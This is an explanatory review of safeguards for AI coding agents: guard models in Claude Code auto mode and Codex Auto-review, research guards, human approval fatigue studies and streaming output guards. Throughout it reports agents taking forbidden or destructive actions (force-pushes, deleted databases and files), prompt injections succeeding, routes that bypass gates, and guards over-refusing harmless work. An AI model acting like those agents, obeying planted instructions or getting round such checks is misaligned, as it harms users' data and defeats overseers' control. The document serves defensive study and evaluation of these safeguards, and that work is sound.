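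Whether the second stage is worth adding depends on how common harmful actions are and what they do. Suppose, for illustration, that one call in a thousand is harmful. In 100,000 calls, the first stage alone would catch 93 of the 100 harmful ones and stop about 8,500 harmless ones. Both stages together would catch 83 and stop about 400, so ten more harmful actions would get through and about 8,100 fewer harmless ones would be stopped. I would accept that for edits to files with a backup, but not for bank transfers.

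An operator can treat effects that can't be undone more strictly, and Anthropic has since moved toward doing so. Its guard model is now designed never to approve sending code or secrets outside the user's environment. A user who wants to do this must leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

At a 0.4% false-alarm rate, an agent that made 200 calls would have about a 55% chance of at least one false alarm if errors were independent. A gate that ended the run at every denial would be close to unusable at that length. Because the agent can try another route, a false alarm usually leads to only one retry.

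The 17% figure corresponds to about nine misses in 52 cases, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so they leave out any overeager action that nobody noticed. Anthropic tuned the first stage on these same cases, so its 6.6% may be better than it would achieve on new ones.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the guard model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, one user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the guard model took this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the history on the server. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

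### Auto mode in use

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) adds evidence from real use. Anthropic had a model grade sessions from May and June that its safety systems had already flagged, scoring the severity of any harm and how explicitly the user had asked for it. A severity of 7 out of 10 meant something like deleting rows from a live database. Harmful actions that scored 7 or higher and that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

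However, users chose their own mode, and some may approve actions by hand because their work is risky. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't measure how often harm occurs in ordinary ones. A controlled experiment with 1,053 paid testers avoided self-selection and also favoured auto mode.

Anthropic then worked with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to look for weaknesses in the guard model. Over two weeks, Apollo inserted artificial attacks into records of real programming sessions and gave Anthropic some of those that succeeded. Anthropic strengthened the guard model, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it was protecting. Apollo then tested it again on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The guard model caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both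 sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. This suggests that the improvement was not limited to the attacks Anthropic had seen. Apollo designed the attacks to find failures, so 7% is not an estimate of the miss rate in everyday use.

A third exercise shows that it can be hard to separate the gate's contribution from the agent's. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, made 720 prompt injection attempts against each of several models. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with the gate switched off, so the gate had almost no successful attacks to prevent. The difference was larger for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where 19.03% of attacks succeeded with full access and 5.83% with OpenAI's automatic reviewer. Trajectory Labs had developed the attacks against an older Claude model, and OpenAI updated its reviewer shortly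 before Anthropic published the results.

### Codex Auto-review

Codex runs most actions in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that limits which files the agent can change and normally cuts off the network. Auto-review, a separate agent, reviews only actions that need to cross that boundary, weighing the user's intent, the security policy and the likely effect. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, it can approve a low-risk action, or a high-risk one that the user has sufficiently authorised. A user can override a denial, but according to OpenAI's documentation, the reviewer treats the override as context and may still refuse if the policy forbids the action.

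*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates Auto-review with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to Auto-review, which approved 713 and denied 7. Codex continued by a safer route after four of the denials. It stopped and asked the user after the other three, whereas manual approval would have interrupted people 720 times.

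In a sample of internal work from March 2026, Auto-review approved 99.1% of the actions that needed to leave the sandbox. When actions that stayed inside are included, 99.93% went ahead. These figures measure convenience more than the quality of the approvals. Auto-review's decisions were compared with requests that users had approved, and users approve nearly everything, so agreement with them is weak evidence that the approvals were right.

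For safety, Trębacz and colleagues used mostly artificial cases, because dangerous actions are rare in real traffic.

| Threat | Share caught | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Overeager actions | 90.3% | 9.7% |
| Prompt injection: running hostile code, stealing secrets, uploading data | 99.3% | 0.7% |
| Prompt injection, with deletion and tampering included | 90.2% | 9.8% |
| MonitoringBench (hard version) | 96.1% | 3.9% |

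The two rows on prompt injection show how much the results depend on which cases are included. Trębacz and colleagues explain that the reviewer mostly let the additional cases through because it judged them not serious enough, and that researchers often agreed. The MonitoringBench test counted a run as caught if the reviewer would have rejected any action in it, which is easier than catching the specific harmful action.

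OpenAI's 9.7% miss rate on overeager actions is lower than the 17% for Anthropic's auto mode, but OpenAI used artificial cases and Anthropic used real sessions, so the figures don't show which gate is better.

### When the request leaves the limits unstated

An independent test found far worse results for both products. Yang and colleagues ran Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on 128 maintenance tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files, and compared each action with an answer key. The gates approved 13 of 24 forbidden actions in Claude Code (54%), 78 of 84 in Codex (93%) and 28 of 35 in Qwen Code (80%). They also blocked 10% to 37% of permitted actions. Statistically, the gates were no more likely to block a forbidden action than a permitted one.

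Most of the trouble came from incomplete requests. Of the 143 forbidden actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared in neither the user's request nor any tool result. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old files from a range of tickets. The answer key allowed deleting only the user's own files, but nobody had told the agent or the gate. Yang and colleagues then added a sentence stating the limits and had each gate judge the same actions again.

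| Product | Misses, original request | Misses, limits stated | False alarms, original request | False alarms, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Unlike changing the threshold, this reduced both kinds of error, because it gave the gate more information. The agents benefited even more. They repeated all the tasks with the limits stated and didn't propose a forbidden action in any of the 384 runs.

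The benchmark is deliberately ambiguous, and the added sentences came from the answer key, so they were more complete than a busy user's would be. Still, Anthropic warned at launch, in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, that the gate might let risky actions through when the user's intent was unclear, and the test suggests this weakness is large. In the customer-records run, the instruction "delete only records that also share a date of birth" would probably have protected the parent and child better than a more capable guard model.

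A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, while the owner's name appears in an earlier tool result. Even with the limits stated, guard models across ten model settings missed 60% of forbidden cancellations when they did not receive tool results, compared with 4% when they did. This is evidence against Anthropic's view that the guard model rarely needs tool results, although Yang and colleagues did not test whether attackers could exploit the extra text.

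In one test with the limits stated, Codex's reviewer also rated 30 forbidden actions as poorly authorised but only medium-risk, and approved 16 of them. In 15 of those cases, its explanation mentioned that the action was reversible or small. An agent still needs permission to delete a colleague's files even if the deletion can be undone, although reversibility is a good reason to tolerate a mistake.

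### Guard models from research, and the value of a reason

Researchers have also trained small guard models to judge tool calls. In *ToolSafe*, Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026) trained one to assess whether the user's request is harmful, whether the proposed call follows from a planted instruction, and how safe the call is. They then tested different ways of responding when the model flags something. The table gives results for an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in which attackers plant instructions in the material the agent reads. The version that stopped the run also used a separate input filter.

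| Response to a flagged action | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No guard model | 56.2% | 26.9% |
| Stop the run | 1.0% | 20.8% |
| Return the guard model's analysis to the agent | 1.2% | 42.8% |

Stopping the run and adding the guard model's analysis to the agent's prompt both nearly eliminated successful attacks, but stopping the run also discarded legitimate work. An agent given the analysis could ignore the planted instruction and continue the task. With Qwen2.5-14B, a smaller agent model, returning the analysis kept the completion rate at about 43%, the same as without a guard model, while stopping the run cut it to 36%.

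The content of the feedback affects how well a guard model works. On another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, 86.5% of attacks on the Qwen agent succeeded without a guard model. That fell to 26% when the agent received only a safety rating and to 7% when it received the full analysis. With the full analysis, the agent also completed more of its tasks (58% against 52%).

*From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, a later paper by Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), casts doubt on how well ToolSafe preserves useful work with newer agents. When attackers planted instructions in tool results, an agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 36% of its tasks without a guard model and only 10% with ToolSafe, although successful attacks fell from 89% to 5%. Sun and colleagues' own system adds an "update" verdict, which tells the agent to drop the unsafe part of its plan and keep the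 rest. With this system, 6% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 81% of its tasks. Sun and colleagues were testing a rival to their own design, but the pattern held for all three agents on which they compared the two.

*StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a guard model on generated pairs of runs that are identical up to a risky step, where one continues safely and the other unsafely. This teaches the model to judge the action and not its surroundings. On AgentDojo and a similar benchmark, AgentDyn, the model cut the average attack success rate by 77.3%, which implies a fall from about 23% to 5%, while task completion dropped by 2.8 percentage points. On AgentHarm, which tests agents with requests for help with crimes such as fraud, the score for malicious actions fell from 22.8 to 3.4, but completion of harmless tasks fell from 70.9% to 52.8%, a much larger drop than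 on the other two benchmarks.

Explaining why an action was blocked could also teach a hijacked agent what to avoid next time. Anthropic therefore uses the denial message to instruct the agent not to work around the block, and OpenAI monitors for attempts to game its reviewer.

### Effects that the command does not reveal

Even with clear limits, a guard model may be unable to tell what a command will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command that clears out temporary files and rebuilds a program. A file in each project defines what the command deletes, so the same command could remove temporary files in one project and the source code and its entire history in another. A guard model that reads only the command cannot distinguish the two cases.

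The Caper system first runs the agent's command in an isolated copy of the workspace with no network access. It records which files changed, which secrets the command read and what connections it attempted, then gives a guard model a short report. If the guard model approves, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise, it restores the earlier state and tells the agent why.

Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks in which the user asks the agent to run a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each is paired with a harmless task that has the same request and command. With Claude Code's auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 6.9% when Caper replaced the built-in guard. Both versions used an agent and a guard model from companies other than Anthropic, so the results don't measure Claude Code as customers use it.

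A stricter guard model is a poor substitute for the missing facts. Without the report, Caper's guard model blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins, compared with 1.0% when it had the report. On SABER, a broader set of 682 programming tasks, harm occurred in 19.7% of tasks with no gate, 14.8% to 18.8% with five gates that read only text, and 6.7% with Caper.

Rehearsing a command in a sandbox depends on a realistic copy of whatever the command changes. A rehearsal can record that an agent tried to send an email or a payment, but it cannot show what the recipient would do with it. A malicious program might also detect the sandbox and run harmlessly until it is outside.

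### Harm spread over several steps

Sometimes no single action looks harmful. An agent might export a customer list to a file, move the file to a shared folder, and later publish that folder on the shop's website. Each step could be part of a legitimate task. A check that evaluates each call in isolation would have little basis for blocking any step before the last, and even then it would need information about the folder's contents.

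Auto mode's guard model receives the earlier tool calls and can connect some of these steps. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the guard model is instructed to judge what the script does. LEANGUARD's rules about the order of actions address the same problem more rigidly.

When an agent hands part of its task to a second agent, the instructions it gives look as if they came from the user. Claude Code therefore checks those instructions at the handoff. When the second agent finishes, the guard model reviews everything it did, but by then it can only attach a warning to the results.

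Wu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could split a harmful change into commands that each look harmless. Neither of their benchmarks includes such an attacker, so we can't infer from Caper's low rate of harm how it would perform against one.

### Actions that never reach the gate

Every error rate so far describes actions that the gate examined, but an agent may also be able to act by a route that bypasses the gate. Toyoda, Leung and U (2026), in *guardscope*, analysed the routes by which an agent's decisions can take effect and the places where operators usually put checks. They concluded that a third of the routes bypass every check outside the operating system's kernel, the core software that controls access to files, programs and the network. Combining several checks outside the kernel provides more information about the actions they already cover, but leaves those routes unchecked.

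A check in the kernel can cover nearly all the routes in principle. However, it has much less information to use, because it detects that a program opened a file but not which task or tool call was responsible. Coverage can also fall short in practice. The one kernel-level product that Toyoda and colleagues ran left 8 of 15 test actions unchecked. Their experiments tested only four of the routes, and the rest of the conclusion is based on analysis. They also stress that "checked" means only that an action passed through the checkpoint, which may still have given the wrong result.

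Some gaps are deliberate. In OpenAI's example, Codex's reviewer never examined 93% of the actions because they stayed in the sandbox. That is reasonable if the sandbox contains nothing the user would mind losing. But Trębacz and colleagues caution that a model hiding its intentions could act inside the sandbox without triggering a review, and they recommend other kinds of monitoring for that risk.

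For the most damaging actions, an operator can put a check at the service that carries them out. For example, a confirmation step at Railway would have applied to the request that deleted PocketOS's database, however the agent sent it.

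## Human approval before an action runs

A person, rather than a guard model, can decide whether an action runs. In OpenAI's software kit for building agents, a developer marks the tools that need approval. When the agent calls one of them, the software pauses the run and records a request. Once someone approves or rejects it, the run resumes where it stopped. If nobody is available, the application can store the paused run and continue it later. OpenAI suggests pausing before actions with side effects, such as cancellations, edits and shell commands.

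In the customer-records run, an employee would see the request to delete forty records before the agent deleted any of them. This protects the three real customers only if the employee reads the request and can tell from it that something is wrong.

### Why people stop reading

In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of its permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%. An approval rate that high doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests are harmless. If 1% of requests were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99%.

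Many users avoid the prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had a rule automatically approving some shell commands. According to Anthropic, 5% allowed every shell command, and another 43% had rules nearly as broad, such as one for all Python commands. At some point, 62% of users had turned off the prompts entirely or for a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found a settings file that always allowed Codex to launch another copy of itself without the restrictions.

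Researchers call declining attention to permission requests *approval fatigue*. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked 107 software practitioners how they handle these requests. Just under half said they read them carefully, a third said they skim, and a fifth said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These answers are self-reported, so actual diligence is probably lower. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of using an agent to save time.

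People disregarded warnings before AI agents existed. Salerno and colleagues cite research showing that people paid less attention to security warnings after repeated exposure. In 2022, a Citigroup trader overrode a set of warnings on a mistaken order. A related problem is *automation bias*, the tendency to defer to an automated system instead of checking it. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced a defect. They readily found the defect when it made a test fail, but when the tests passed, they often missed it and remained confident in the work. The participants were reviewing finished code, but a person at an approval prompt is in a similar position because the action has not run and nothing has visibly failed.

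### The 1,053-tester study

Anthropic directly measured the effect before it made auto mode the default. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in an environment set up for the purpose. The testers knew someone was evaluating them but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did nothing, because only the text had changed. Anthropic also ran auto mode on the same commands.

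The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89.0%). Anthropic also published the number of commands that only one of the two stopped, and the other cells of this table follow by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

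Requiring approval from both a tester and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for auto mode alone. A person would have had to answer every prompt to achieve that gain of 0.6 percentage points. The testers caught six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, but they would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to auto mode's. This suggests that they mostly refused commands that were also easy for auto mode to catch.

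Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue would produce this decline. But unless the dangerous command appeared at a random point in the session, some of the decline may reflect which testers reached the later prompts, since those who got to the fiftieth prompt quickly may have been approving without reading from the start.

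The study is good evidence that routine approval prompts are a weak safeguard. The sample is large, both sides judged the same commands, and the gap is far too wide to be chance. It is much weaker evidence about people protecting something of their own. The testers had no code or customers to lose, and some may have assumed that nothing in a prepared environment could do damage. But people who know they are being evaluated often take more care than usual, so the bias could run in either direction.

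The published results also leave out false alarms, the harmless requests that testers refused. A reviewer who refused every prompt would have caught all 1,053 commands. Auto mode's 0.4% false alarm rate comes from a different set of actions. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepted on his blog that asking people to click "OK" every few steps does not produce safe behaviour, but pointed out that auto mode would still have let 11% of the commands through.

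These figures also don't measure how well a careful expert would do on a few selected prompts. The testers saw the dangerous command among dozens of routine ones. A database administrator who sees two requests a day, both about a database she runs, has more time for each and knows what normal looks like. If she caught half of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, she and auto mode together would stop 995 of 1,053, or 94.5%, but no one has measured whether she would. She would also have to see those commands, and a system that sends her only the actions auto mode finds suspicious would never show her the ones it missed. The operator therefore has to choose her prompts by some other criterion, such as whether the action can be undone.

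### What the prompt leaves out

Even an attentive reviewer may not have enough information to judge an action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had set the agent to run without asking. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but a user who approves it is approving whatever the script does, which the prompt doesn't show.

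In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested how much better people do with more information. In one example, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. A planted instruction leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, so nothing in the request itself looks wrong.

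Eighty volunteers each judged twelve requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four designs.

| What the prompt displayed | Unsafe requests approved (of 120) | Harmless requests approved (of 120) | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 66 (55%) | 110 (92%) | 16 s |
| The exact details of the tool call | 52 (43%) | 108 (90%) | 23 s |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 39 (33%) | 105 (88%) | 39 s |
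| The same facts, with a statement of the combined consequence | 29 (24%) | 103 (86%) | 33 s |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. The last two designs contained identical facts, and the difference between them could be due to chance. After adjustment, it was 7.9 percentage points in favour of the consequence statement, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points in its favour to 3.8 against. Half of the requests were unsafe, far more than a real user would meet, which presumably kept the volunteers alert. Even with all the information, they approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. Operators also can't review every action this way, because spending half a minute on each of 200 actions would take more than an hour and a half.

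### Fewer and larger decisions

One remedy for reviewer fatigue is to ask for approval less often. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who judges the first 25 requests perfectly and then becomes steadily less reliable. Sending this reviewer every action let 57% of the dangerous ones through, because the reviewer was worn out by the time many of them arrived. Sending only the riskiest 64% of actions reduced that to 42%. The study had no human participants, and its result follows from the fatigue Turan assumed. But if people tire in roughly this way, adding approval requests can make a system less safe.

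In one experiment, showing people fewer approval prompts did not make them better at refusing excessive actions that sounded helpful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who had to approve all 18 actions let 40% of the excessive ones through. A second group saw only 10 prompts, because a model had approved the other actions, and let 46% through. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so the experiment is weak evidence about long sessions.

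A third group wrote rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They could set each rule to "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so most decisions still reached them as prompts. An "ask" rule protects people only if they are willing to refuse later, and this group approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about. Seventeen of the 35 people approved at least one action that they had earlier said the assistant should never take.

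Another option is to ask users to approve larger decisions. Claude Code can present a plan before it starts work, and users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. People may look harder at plans, as Anthropic infers, but a plan also contains more to object to. If a plan bundled 16 separate decisions and users objected to each at the same 3% rate, they would reject 39% of plans without paying any more attention. People also reject harmless plans because they would prefer another approach.

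The better argument for plans is that they can make the decisive choice easy to see. In the customer-records run, a plan would show that the agent intends to treat records with the same name and address as duplicates. An employee who knows that families shop there could object immediately. When the agent later asks to delete forty records, that choice may be hard to notice in a list of account numbers.

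Approving a plan can't replace later checks, though. The user approves the plan before the agent has discovered the open orders, and an attacker's instructions may reach the agent afterward. Users also struggle to judge plans. In the *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) experiments, letting people edit an agent's plan sometimes made a good plan worse, and being involved did not reliably teach them when to trust the agent. This is probably because language models write plans that look right whether or not they are. Involving people during execution improved accuracy more than involving them in planning.

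In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) placed checkpoints within a task using a model that weighs the time a person spends confirming against the time lost when an early mistake forces the agent to redo its work. Of 48 participants, 39 preferred these checkpoints to a single confirmation at the end, and tasks took 13.5% less time. The model minimises time, so an operator worried about harm would need to add a checkpoint before any step that can't be undone.

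Agents may take few irreversible steps. Anthropic had Claude classify almost a million tool calls by its customers' agents and estimated that 0.8% were irreversible. At that rate, an agent that made 200 calls would need approval for one or two of them. Waghmare and Sufi found that more than half of state-changing tools are irreversible, but agents use some tools far more than others, so the two findings are compatible. Irreversible calls can also come in bursts, such as the forty emails in the customer-records run. A sensible prompt would present those emails together as one decision with a list of recipients.

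Operators can remove many of the remaining approval prompts by limiting what an agent can reach. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that a sandbox cut prompts in Claude Code by 84%.

### When the agent decides to ask

An agent can also stop on its own when it lacks information. Claude Code stops to ask clarifying questions over twice as often on the hardest tasks as on the simplest, and it does so more often than users interrupt it. The most common reason, in 35% of stops, is to offer the user a choice between approaches. In only 11% does it ask for approval or confirmation. Anthropic acknowledges that some of these questions may be unnecessary or badly timed.

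*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents ask the right questions. The researchers took database and programming tasks and removed or obscured several facts that the agent could not work out for itself. The agent could ask a simulated colleague, who answered only questions aimed at a real gap. With all the facts supplied, models current at the time solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks. When they had to decide what to ask, the best solved fewer than 40% of the database tasks and roughly a tenth of the programming tasks. Some models rarely asked and guessed confidently, while others asked broad questions that did not address the gaps. A smaller model that was trained with rewards for well-aimed questions asked better ones and solved more tasks, including tasks of a kind it had not trained on.

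Asking good questions matters for safety because many harmful actions stem from limits the user never stated. When Yang and colleagues added one sentence about limits to each request, their agents stopped proposing forbidden actions altogether. A good question at the start, such as whose files the agent may delete, could get the user to state such limits and make dozens of later approval prompts unnecessary.

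Some designers want agents to learn when to ask for approval. *Hedwig* (Shukla, 2026) describes a programming agent that draws up guidelines from a developer's past decisions and feedback, then checks in less often on familiar work. Such an agent risks learning from decisions people made when they were tired. Salerno and colleagues point out that a developer who keeps clicking "allow" may be in a hurry, so the clicks are weak evidence of what the developer would want after stopping to think.

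### What a person can add

The strongest reason to keep human approval is that the user has the authority to give or refuse consent, while auto mode has to infer it. When auto mode misses a dangerous action, it has typically recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user consented. Consent means little unless the person asked is entitled to give it, so a request to delete a colleague's files should go to the colleague. The agent must also respect a refusal. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a user who turned down several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and carried on another way. The user could not tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users reject a whole approach as well as a single action.

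People also know things that a guard model can't take into account because they never appear in the agent's record. An employee may recognise two of the "duplicate" customers as a mother and daughter, or know that the finance team needs the old files until Friday.

Accountability is a reason to require approval only if the approver has enough information to judge the action. An approval shows who accepted a risk, which matters to an employer or a customer if something goes wrong. But it is unfair to hold someone responsible for a decision they made from a file name and a one-line description. A feeling of control also doesn't show that the arrangement works. Yan's participants reported high control under all three designs, including the one that blocked the fewest excessive actions.

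Anthropic argues against rules requiring a person to approve every action, because they would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. But it doesn't recommend leaving everything to auto mode either. When it introduced the feature, it called auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully. In the August announcement, which contains the 1,053-tester study, it still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. The request that deleted PocketOS's database would have been such a change. A prompt stating that it would also erase every backup on the volume would have given someone at the company a clear reason to refuse.

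## Stopping a model's output partway through

A person can approve a tool call but can't review a response as fast as a model writes it. At 80 tokens a second, a model writes about 60 words in the time a person reads four or five, so stopping a response partway through requires a guard model.

Stopping a model's output partway through matters most for text that goes straight to a reader or another program, and less for tool calls, which do nothing until they are complete.

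### Checking schedules and buffers

A developer first has to choose when the guard runs. Yu and colleagues write this *checking schedule* as a list of token positions. For a response of T tokens, the schedule is (1, 2, …, T) if the guard runs at every token and (T) if it runs only once, at the end. A sentence-level guard runs at each sentence boundary and at the last token. At each scheduled position, the guard uses the user's request and the response so far to estimate the probability that the response is unsafe. If the estimate reaches a threshold, the software stops the response.

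The developer also has to choose what happens to new text while a check is running. The application can show each token immediately and cut off the stream if a check fails, or it can hold the text in a *buffer* and show it only after the text passes the check.

Suppose a model writes 80 tokens a second and a guard checks the text every 10 tokens, taking 0.2 seconds each time. In the worst case, the text becomes recognisably harmful just after a check has begun. The model writes nine more tokens before the next check starts and another 16 (80 × 0.2) while it runs. Without a buffer, up to 25 harmful tokens, or about one sentence, appear on the screen after the guard could in principle have caught them. In general:

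exposure ≤ (tokens between checks − 1) + (tokens per second × seconds per check)

A buffer keeps the reader from seeing any of these tokens, but it delays all the text. The model takes 0.125 seconds to write the first ten tokens and the guard takes 0.2 seconds to check them, so the reader waits about a third of a second for the first words. The table applies the same arithmetic to a 500-token response.

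| Checking schedule | Number of checks | Harmful tokens shown without a buffer | Wait for the first text with a buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every token | 500 | up to 16 | 0.21 s |
| Every 10 tokens | 50 | up to 25 | 0.33 s |
| Every sentence of 20 tokens | 25 | up to 35 | 0.45 s |
| Once, at the end | 1 | up to 500 | 6.45 s |

The top two rows assume that a new check can start before the last one has finished. A guard that handles one check at a time can start only one every 16 tokens, so scheduling checks more often doesn't help, and the exposure in both rows rises to about 31.

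A buffer is more useful against leaks than against long dangerous explanations. A password or phone number fits easily into 25 tokens, so a guard without a buffer would stop the response only after it had revealed the secret. Working instructions for a weapon run to hundreds of tokens, and the first 25 are of little use to anyone.

### SentGuard: showing text one sentence late

Yu and colleagues' SentGuard checks a model's output after each sentence and keeps the text hidden in a buffer until then. When a sentence ends, the software sends the request and the response so far to the guard, while the model continues with the next sentence. If the guard passes the text, the application displays the sentence. If not, the software stops the model, and the reader never sees the flagged sentence. The display runs about one sentence behind the model.

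This overlap removes most of the delay. Yu and colleagues simulated it with responses averaging 160 tokens, split into 16 chunks of about ten tokens, and checks that took 36 milliseconds each. Pausing the model for every check would delay the end of a response by 576 milliseconds. Checking each chunk while the model writes the next one reduces that delay to 36 milliseconds, the time for the final check, at speeds up to 160 tokens a second. At those speeds, the model takes at least 62.5 milliseconds to write a chunk, so each earlier check finishes before the next chunk does. At 320 tokens a second, it writes a chunk in 31 milliseconds, so the guard falls slightly behind each time and the total delay grows to 102.5 milliseconds. Before seeing anything, the reader waits for the first chunk to be written and checked, which takes about 0.16 seconds at 80 tokens a second.

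The guard is a small language model with 4 billion parameters. Yu and colleagues trained it on complete responses and on responses cut off at the end of a sentence, with many of the cuts close to where the first sign of harm appears. On the WildGuardTest benchmark, a guard trained only on complete responses caught 61% of unsafe responses within the first two sentences. Adding the cut-off responses to the training data raised this to 89%.

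They then compared SentGuard with seven other models on five benchmarks. The table gives averages, calculated from the published results where Yu and colleagues do not report them. A safe response counts as a false alarm if the guard flags it at any point.

| Guard | Unsafe responses caught within two sentences | Safe responses flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SentGuard | 90.5% | 7.4% |
| WildGuard-7B | 80.1% | 22.3% |
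| Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen | 77.9% | 18.5% |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 73.7% | 22.9% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B-Stream | 69.6% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 66.3% | 17.8% |
| LlamaGuard4-12B | 58.1% | 11.5% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 53.6% | 9.0% |

The comparison favours SentGuard somewhat. One of the five benchmarks, StreamSafe, comes from the same collection as its training data. Most of the rival guards were built to judge complete responses, and GPT-5.5 and Gemini-3.5-Flash are general-purpose models with no special training for the task. SentGuard's lead is smaller without StreamSafe, but it still catches 90.7% within two sentences, compared with 84.7% for WildGuard-7B, and raises half as many false alarms.

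SentGuard's advantage is almost entirely in timing. When the guards judged complete responses, its average F1 score was 88.7, and the best rival's was 88.5. F1 combines misses and false alarms, and a perfect guard scores 100.

A false alarm rate of 7.4% would be intolerable in a general chat product because it would cut off about one in 14 harmless responses. However, the benchmarks contain an unusual amount of sensitive material, so the rate in ordinary use should be lower.

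Yu and colleagues count "within two sentences" from the start of the response, not from the start of the harm. If a response turns harmful in its fifth sentence, a guard that flags the second gets full credit for early detection, even though the text was still harmless at that point. The guard may have predicted the harm from the user's request or reacted to an alarming word.

### Judging a sentence before its end

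Suppose the final report in the customer-records run has reached the words "I emailed every customer affected". Two of the emails failed, so the sentence is false if it ends there but true if it continues with "except two". Even a guard with the full record of the run could not tell from the text so far which it will be.

Guards that look for dangerous content have the same difficulty. *FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes two errors this causes. One is over-refusal, where a guard stops harmless text because it resembles the beginning of something harmful. For example, it might cut off a response about preventing overdoses at the word "overdose". The other is a miss, where a guard fails to catch harmful text because the harm lies in the meaning of a whole passage and no single token reveals it.

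Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *NExT-Guard*, compared the point where each guard would have stopped a response with the point where the harmful text began. They took 300 responses in which the unsafe part was easy to locate and had people mark the explicitly harmful tokens. Two guards that judge every token, Qwen3Guard-8B-Stream and SCM-7B, tended to stop the response well before the first marked token.

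Firing early did no damage on these 300 responses, since all of them would have become harmful. A guard that correctly predicts harm from the request and the opening words is better than one that waits. But Fang and colleagues suspect that the guards were reacting to individual keywords, which would also make them stop harmless responses containing the same words. Their experiment can't distinguish good prediction from keyword matching because it had no matching set of responses that begin the same way and stay harmless.

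Overall, Fang and colleagues' own system, NExT-Guard, fired at about the point in a response where the harm began. It uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that re-expresses a model's internal state as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many of these features correspond to recognisable concepts. Fang and colleagues compared the features' activity on safe and unsafe examples and kept the 32 or so that best separated the two. During generation, the software adds up their activity, giving more weight to the features that separated the examples better, and stops the response when the total crosses a threshold. This method doesn't need labels for individual tokens, which are expensive and often a matter of opinion.

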